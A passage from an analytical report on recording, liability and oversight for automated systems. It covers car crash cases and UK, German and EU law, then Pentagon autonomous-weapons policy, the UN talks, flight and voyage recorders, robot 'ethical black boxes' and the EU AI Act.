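Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal court for the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs defended the verdict in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still asking the court to overturn it on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

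### Finding out why the software decided as it did

Uber's logs show that the software changed its classification of Herzberg, but not why. A perception network turns millions of sensor values into a label through calculations that don't correspond to reasons a person could understand. Saving every intermediate number would not help much, because nobody could tell which of them represented a bicycle.

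Investigators can instead rerun the network and change one thing at a time. Suppose they use the original sensor data to make 100 versions of the scene without the bicycle and 100 with it. If the network recognises a pedestrian in 90 of the versions without the bicycle and 15 of those with it, the bicycle probably caused much of the error. The test requires the original weights and the sensor data as the network received it, so compressed video may not be good enough. The edited scenes must also resemble real sensor data closely enough that the editing itself doesn't cause mistakes.

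A test like this can show what would have changed the network's answer, but not whether the maker should have caught the mistake. It would take many more scenes to show that the network would make the same mistake with another person on another street.

In both cases, though, design choices explained much of what happened. Uber's engineers had written software that could label someone a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, and there was no crosswalk where Herzberg crossed. Tesla had designed its automatic braking for objects in the car's lane. A company can explain such choices without interpreting a neural network, so the difficulty of interpreting one should not excuse the company from answering questions about design.

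### Britain's authorised companies

Vasquez and McGee were both legally the drivers. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, each car officially authorised to drive itself must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually the maker or software developer, which is responsible for how the car behaves. If the car runs a red light, the regulator can fine that company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend the authorisation.

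The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from how the car drives itself. The immunity does not cover duties such as insuring the car and staying fit to drive. It also ends if the car signals the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. A prosecution could therefore depend on the exact time of the signal, and timestamps in whole seconds may be too coarse to establish it.

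The immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because she was supervising a prototype. It would not have protected McGee either, because a Level 2 car does not legally count as self-driving. The Act does make it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could lead people to think a car can safely drive itself without supervision.

Companies and some of their managers can also commit a crime by withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. A company that left a fact out of its account, as Cruise did in California, would have much more to fear from this law than from a fine. The threat should make companies investigate before they report, though it may also make them have lawyers check every sentence.

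Under a separate 2018 Act, the car's insurer pays injured people first and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to win a dispute about software before they are compensated. The 2024 Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent more of them, without assigning blame. Keeping these investigations separate from decisions about blame encourages engineers to speak openly. American law has a similar separation, and Judge Bloom kept the NTSB's opinions on an earlier crash out of the *Benavides* trial.

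In June 2025 the government said it planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. Under that timetable, private drivers will not have the immunity before late 2027.

### Germany's duty to record who was driving

Since 2017, section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required data recording in cars in which a driver can hand over to an automated system and may have to take over again. The car must save its position and the time whenever control passes between driver and system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault.

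The authorities that punish traffic offences can request this data, but only as much as they need. Someone with a legal claim after a crash can get it from the car's registered keeper by showing that the car was involved and that the data is necessary for the claim. The law requires the data to be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash.

These entries can show whether the driver or the system was in control when a car hit a cyclist, but they don't record whether the system detected the cyclist. This gap usually matters little for compensation, because German law already makes the keeper liable for most injuries that a car causes, whoever was driving. The entries are more useful for deciding whether to prosecute the driver, or whether the keeper's insurer can recover the compensation from the car's maker.

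The law requires the keeper to provide the data, but the keeper may be the cyclist's opponent in court and may be unable to read the memory. A 2021 law on driverless vehicles added a longer list of data that the keeper must store and give to the federal vehicle authority on request.

### The European Union's disclosure duty

The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, is the most direct response to the kind of dispute that delayed *Benavides*. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the 1985 directive still governs cars already sold by then. The new directive treats software as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update, or for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

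An injured person must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once the person has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.

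If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm. If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm.

The last presumption matters most for learned software. Even after disclosure, a claimant may find it excessively difficult to prove why a network made a mistake. In that case, if a defect or a causal link is at least likely, the court must presume what the claimant cannot prove. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence, so it has a strong reason to keep good records.

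If *Benavides* had involved a car covered by these rules, the plaintiffs could have asked the court to presume a defect when Tesla said it could not find the snapshot. Tesla might have replied that it did not have the snapshot and that the directive covers only evidence at the maker's disposal. The confirmation message would then have been crucial, because it showed that Tesla had received the data. Without an independent record of what a maker has received, it is hard to tell whether the maker sincerely failed to find the data or is being dishonest.

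The amount would also have been different. The Florida jury's figures imply total losses of about $129 million, and Tesla owed a third of that. Under the directive, a third party's contribution, such as McGee's, does not reduce a maker's liability to the victim, so Tesla would have had to pay the whole loss and then try to recover McGee's share from him. However, the directive gives victims compensation but no punitive damages.

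### Who should see the record

In the United States, a 2015 federal law makes the data in an event data recorder the property of the car's owner or lessee. Others generally need the owner's or lessee's consent or a court order to access it, with exceptions for federal safety investigations, medical emergencies and anonymised research. The law covers crash recorders, so it does not settle who can see a snapshot stored on a manufacturer's server.

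Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products the right to access and share the data those products generate. This covers readily available measurements such as speed, but probably not everything that proprietary software infers from them. An owner might therefore receive the radar readings but not the software's classification of a detected object as a bicycle.

| Who wants the record | Legitimate use | Main risk | Reasonable limit |
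|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Contesting a fine or supporting a claim | Spying on others who drive the car, or deleting evidence | A readable copy, with no power to alter the original |
| Maker | Finding and fixing the fault | Losing or withholding data that harms its defence | A duty to preserve everything from a serious crash |
| Police | Establishing whether someone committed an offence | Searching through months of journeys | A legal request limited to the incident |
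| Injured person | Proving what went wrong | Exposing trade secrets or other people's data | Full crash data, with sensitive parts for experts only |

Makers' objections to disclosure are partly about competition. In *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve employees of autonomous vehicle companies who worked with crash and near-crash data, and found that companies treat safety knowledge as private because it gives them an edge. A well-prepared set of crash data can reveal how a company trains and improves its models, and sharing it causes disputes even between teams within a company. Twelve people are too few to represent the industry, but their account is consistent with how little companies publish.

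This is a reasonable argument against giving a rival the whole collection, but a much weaker one against giving an injured person the data from one crash, because fourteen seconds of images and a list of detected objects reveal little about how a company trained its network. If a case depends on the network itself, a neutral laboratory could rerun the network under a confidentiality order and report the results without disclosing the weights.

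Privacy is a better reason for limits, since the images may show passers-by and the position data may show where the driver had been. A court can have faces blurred and restrict the data to the minutes around the crash. It should not normally refuse the injured person all access, because that person needs the record most and often has the least control over it.

A right of access also has to work in practice. Bolado (2025) reports in *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* that a Florida state judge penalised Tesla in another lawsuit for repeatedly failing to produce vehicle-testing documents. When the documents came, their format made them "virtually useless to the plaintiffs".

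Injured people cannot count on another hacker to recover the data. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had tightened access to its crash data and that he could not extract it from a similar crash today. Tighter security protects owners from thieves and stalkers, so regulators should not ask makers to weaken it. Regulators could instead require cars to send an encrypted copy of the crash data to an independent custodian after every serious crash, and let a court decide who receives the key. The custodian's store would be an obvious target for attackers, but it would hold only minutes of data from crashed cars rather than years of everyone's journeys.

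## Applying the safeguards to weapons, aircraft, ships and robots

Built-in safeguards are harder to apply to weapons than to cars. An American court could order Tesla to pay for the search for its missing data because the company and the victims were within the court's jurisdiction. After a missile strike abroad, the launcher, the wreckage and the survivors may be in different countries, and the government that holds the data may keep it secret. Airliners and ships, by contrast, have had protected recorders and independent investigators for decades, and road transport has copied only some of their methods.

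### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has chosen. The operator can choose a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a category as broad as any tank of a given model.

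The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Writing about the previous version, the think tank CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy.

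Engineers must verify the hardware and software, including by repeated cyber testing. Testers then run the weapon in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who use countermeasures, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they also confirm that developers can reprogram it quickly. Later software changes need new tests to show that critical safety features still work. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator for more input.

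Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the head of research for the first and the head of acquisition for the second. Before fielding, the officials must verify the test evidence, the training, the legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use. If its algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs both reviews again. The signatures identify people an investigator can question, which Uber's crash logs did not do.

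Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The defensive exemption would probably cover systems like the Patriot air-defence missile, which has made fatal mistakes. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Although humans supervised the weapon, they had little information beyond its classification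 of the jet.

The directive counts jamming, decoys and lost communications as possible causes of failure, which is realistic. It also requires data sources that relevant personnel can audit. But unlike the rules for car recorders, it does not specify which data to record, what triggers recording or how long to keep the data, and it gives outsiders no right to see the results.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that experts thought the directive's current version clarified the procedure without adding major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the reviews to be transparent and the waivers rare. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations.

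### A smaller test office and a faster Pentagon

Much of this testing depends on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether weapons have met the standard. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from about 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that it duplicated other work. Some duplication is useful because the services that want a weapon may test it too gently, which is why Congress created the office in 1983. The remaining staff still have to apply the directive, whose wording did not change after the cut.

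The requirements described above come from the 2023 version of the directive, which is due for revision. A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to a Bloomberg story reprinted in Spanish by Formosa Deportiva as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. In July, Just Security described the update as pending and argued for tighter definitions instead of a complete overhaul. The deadline fell in early September.

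The Pentagon has already revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the version approved in April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that future wars may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be true of current practice, since the new passages concern the future. But the Pentagon has not published the doctrine, and the directive does not guarantee that a human will always be in the loop.

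Hegseth also wants weapons to reach troops sooner. On 30 September he created Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027 and try a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Two months later its leaders set near-term deadlines, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational testing. Testers who work beside the users would learn about problems sooner, but the commander who wanted the weapon would also be responsible for evaluating it.

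A memo of 28 September on defences against drones tells officials to issue interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memo asks commanders to weigh the danger of delay, which is fair because people at an undefended base can be killed while officials review test reports. The weak point is deciding what counts as a material change, since a jammer that is harmless at a desert base could disrupt civilian aircraft near a city.

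At least one recent change tightens the rules. Since September, a human has had to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical military software, and projects must record which AI models they used to write or test the software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

### An enemy, a lost link and a secret record

The mileage calculation for cars assumed that future driving would resemble past driving. That assumption is less reliable for weapons, because an enemy studies them to find their weaknesses. Suppose a weapon that recognises tanks makes no mistakes in 300 trials. By the 3/n rule, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, if the battlefield resembles the trials. But if the enemy finds a decoy that fools the weapon nine times in ten, and half the objects it encounters are decoys, the weapon will be wrong about 45%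 of the time.

Testers can play the enemy, but they can try only the tricks they think of. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots has urged caution about testing based on "realistic simulations", and the simulated fog that misled Ghalan and colleagues supports that advice. A simulated enemy is harder to get right than fog because it has to be inventive.

Warnings fail when communications fail. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that searches for a target and then dives into it, to attack a rocket launcher 15 km away. At 50 m/s it arrives in five minutes. Jamming cuts the link after two minutes, and a minute later an ambulance stops beside the launcher. The commander may see the ambulance on another drone's camera but can no longer call off the attack.

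A driverless taxi that loses its connection can stop. A designer could likewise make a munition turn back or destroy itself, but then anyone with a jammer could defeat it. Armed forces therefore have a strong reason to let the munition continue without a connection, so jamming encourages more autonomy when nobody can supervise it.

Recording has similar problems. An explosive weapon usually destroys any recorder on board. If it fails to explode, the enemy may capture the recorder and learn what the sensors can detect, so designers have reason to encrypt or erase the data. Sending the data back requires the link that the enemy is jamming, and the signal may reveal the weapon's position. The launching unit can still keep the orders, the software version, the permitted targets and everything it received before the link failed. These records would show who approved the attack, but not what the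 munition detected in its last three minutes.

Secrecy limits who can use even a complete record. Armed forces have a legitimate reason to hide how a weapon recognises its targets, because an enemy could use the information to fool it. But the same secrecy can hide a mistake. If a defence ministry investigates itself in secret, it is both the actor and the forum in Bovens's terms, and victims learn only what it decides to tell them. The Tornado inquiry suggests a better approach, since Britain published the main causes but not the missile's classification software.

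There is still a good case for these safeguards. Weapons contain ordinary software faults, and tests catch many of them. Armies don't want weapons that attack their own side, so their interests partly match those of civilians. The senior review also creates documents that Congress or an inspector general can demand. But these safeguards are better at rejecting bad weapons than at proving that a good one will recognise civilians in a place the enemy has prepared.

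Limits on use give more reliable protection because they do not depend on the weapon identifying objects correctly. A munition with 20 minutes of fuel, sent over empty desert, can do little harm to civilians even if it mistakes a rock for a radar. Spoofed satellite signals could lead it out of that area, but its fuel would still limit how far it could fly.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

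The December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, called for limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. It also called for testing, a way to deactivate the weapon in time, and "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents. Because these mechanisms are internal, each country would investigate itself.

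The group's chair announced that it had adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, in a session transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been deleted. One of the deleted paragraphs, which covered manufacturing among other matters, had used the word "shall". In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties.

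The group did settle one difficult definition. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded before the adoption that the group's description of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not on what it was designed to do. The Pentagon exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review based on how it intends to use them. A drone that could choose its own targets could therefore fit the UN description and still skip that review if the Pentagon intended to use it only on targets an operator had chosen.

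The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a rulebook. The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

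On 21 November, the countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, and the experts are due to report in 2028. According to Stanciuc, the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. The resulting rules could be binding or optional. Existing laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons, but this forum will add no binding rules on testing them or recording their data until at least 2028.

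### Flight recorders and investigations without blame

Civil aircraft carry far tougher recorders than cars do, and in normal operation no enemy is trying to defeat their safeguards. A large airliner has a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder, which stores at least 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, control positions and engine settings. Their memory has to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C and a month in deep seawater. An underwater beacon helps searchers find them. The recorders from Air France Flight 447 lay about 3,900 m down in the Atlantic for almost two years. Investigators could still read them, and needed them to establish that the stall warning stopped and restarted as the pilots moved the nose.

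Even a recorder with crash-resistant memory can lose evidence if it keeps running after an incident and records over it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The aircraft landed safely, but its voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time to save the recording of the emergency. European rules require newer large aircraft to keep 25 hours of sound.

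Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, contains the international rules for accident investigations. Under these rules, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened normally leads. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives, with the manufacturer's engineers as advisers. The manufacturer therefore contributes expertise without controlling the evidence, whereas Tesla had control when its technician handled the police's computers.

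The separation is meant to encourage candour, as it is for the inspectors in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, and prosecutors and courts can still hold people responsible in their own proceedings. Some of the burden falls on victims, who may have to prove in court what investigators have already found. Protection for the recordings and witness statements can slow their cases, though the factual findings usually become public.

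Airlines also learn from flights that end safely by routinely analysing recorder data for events such as unstable landings. In the United States, pilots can confidentially report mistakes to a system that NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually not impose a penalty.

Road transport lacks most of this. A car's event data recorder has to survive standard crash tests, but it doesn't have to survive an hour in a fire. Driverless fleets collect plenty of data on near misses, but no neutral body routinely receives it. Road crashes kill around 40,000 people a year in the United States, and federal safety investigators examine only a small number of these crashes.

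Waymo's figures imply that its driverless cars had about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 271.3 million miles. An independent body could investigate every one of these as thoroughly as an airliner crash, although nobody could do the same for 40,000 road deaths. It could also investigate many of the near misses.

### Voyage recorders and ships without a crew

Ships have recorders modelled on those in aircraft. International rules require a voyage data recorder on passenger ships and on cargo ships of at least 3,000 gross tonnage on international voyages. It stores the ship's position, speed and heading, radar images, rudder and engine orders, alarms, and sound from the bridge. Models installed since July 2014 keep 48 hours of data in two protected capsules, one fixed to the ship and one that floats free if the ship sinks. They also keep 30 days of data in a third memory inside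 the ship.

The container ship *Dali* showed the limits of such a recorder in March 2024, when it lost power and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, killing six road workers. During the blackout, the recorder continued to record audio from the ship's bridge on backup power, but it received no data from the ship's systems for about a minute. Federal investigators traced the first blackout to a loose wire, which a badly placed label had kept from being fully inserted. They had to inspect the electrical system to find it, because no recorder was monitoring that connection.

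The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous cargo ships, known as the MASS Code. Its working groups agreed that every such ship must have a human master, who may be on shore but must be able to intervene when necessary. Several masters may share a voyage, but only one can be responsible at a time. Responsibility is therefore clearer than for a driverless taxi, where it is split between the company, its software and its remote staff. If the master works from an office on shore, a microphone on the ship's bridge won't pick up what the master says, so the office needs its own recorder, with a clock that matches the ship's.

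Under a timetable revised in June 2025, the IMO plans to adopt a voluntary version of the code in May 2026. After a period of practical experience, it plans to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032. If the IMO keeps to this timetable, then for at least five more years the code will bind shipowners only where a national authority chooses to apply it.

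### The ethical black box

Robots in homes, shops and hospitals have no established recorder or accident investigator. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder to continuously store what the robot senses and its relevant internal state.

Winfield and his colleagues illustrate the need with an imaginary accident. A neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her care robot wanders aimlessly. The robot should have called for help when she stopped moving, but it did not. She may have tripped over it, or it may have failed to detect her fall or tried to call while the wireless connection was down.

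In 2022 they published a draft standard for the recorder. The recorder would store time-stamped sensor readings, commands to the motors, battery level, network status, and the robot's decisions and, where possible, the reasons for them. In the imaginary case, an entry such as "person motionless, call for help" followed by a lost connection would suggest that the network had failed. If there were no such entry, investigators would look at the sensors or the software that interprets their readings. As with cars, a robot that runs on one large neural network may have no meaningful reason to store.

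The trials have been small. Winfield tested a version on the e-puck, a tabletop robot for teaching and research, and the team designed mock accidents in which volunteers play witnesses and investigators. Mock accidents are a sensible way to find missing data fields, but they cannot show whether a company would hand over the record after a real injury. A home robot's recorder stores more intimate data than a car's, so the short retention periods and limited access that suit cars matter even more here.

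| Machine | Main record | How long it lasts | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Speed, braking and airbags; automation events where fitted | Seconds around a crash; months for automation events | Usually police and insurers |
| Airliner | Flight data and cockpit sound | 25 hours of data; 2 or 25 hours of sound | Independent safety investigators |
| Large ship | Navigation data, radar and bridge sound | 48 hours in capsules, 30 days in the ship | Flag state and other affected countries |
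| Home or care robot | Sensor readings and decisions, if the maker adopts the proposal | The designer decides | No dedicated body |

Winfield also led the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a voluntary 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. It sets separate scales, from 0 to 5, for different audiences, such as users, certifiers and accident investigators. On the scale for users, a manual is enough for level 1. At level 3, the user can ask the robot why it just did something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. A hospital could write "level 3 for nurses" into a contract and test whether the robot meets it. The scales measure whether the robot gives the right kind of explanation, which is easier than checking whether the explanation is true.

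### The EU AI Act and the vehicles it leaves out

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, requires some of these safeguards in AI systems it classes as high-risk. Such a system must automatically log events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Its design must let the people overseeing it understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Providers and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

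A provider must report a serious incident to the authorities as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. It must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone died and 2 days if critical infrastructure was seriously disrupted. The 15-day and 10-day limits are longer than the five days American regulators allow for serious car crashes, but the duty covers far more kinds of machine.

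Most of these duties now apply from December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as managing road traffic, and from August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products. The Act does not cover weapons that serve only military purposes.

Cars mostly fall outside the Act too. Article 2 exempts high-risk AI in products covered by several older transport laws, including those on vehicle type-approval, civil aviation and marine equipment, from nearly all of the Act's direct duties. The Act may therefore require logs from an AI system that controls traffic lights but not from a driverless taxi.

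The Act applies to vehicles indirectly. When the European Commission writes new technical rules under the type-approval laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging and human oversight. This obligation gives the Commission a reason to fill gaps in the recording rules, but it does not allow an injured cyclist or a national AI authority to enforce the Act against a carmaker. It also does not cover the duties on log retention and serious incidents, which are in other parts of the Act, so for driverless cars those duties have to come from vehicle law.
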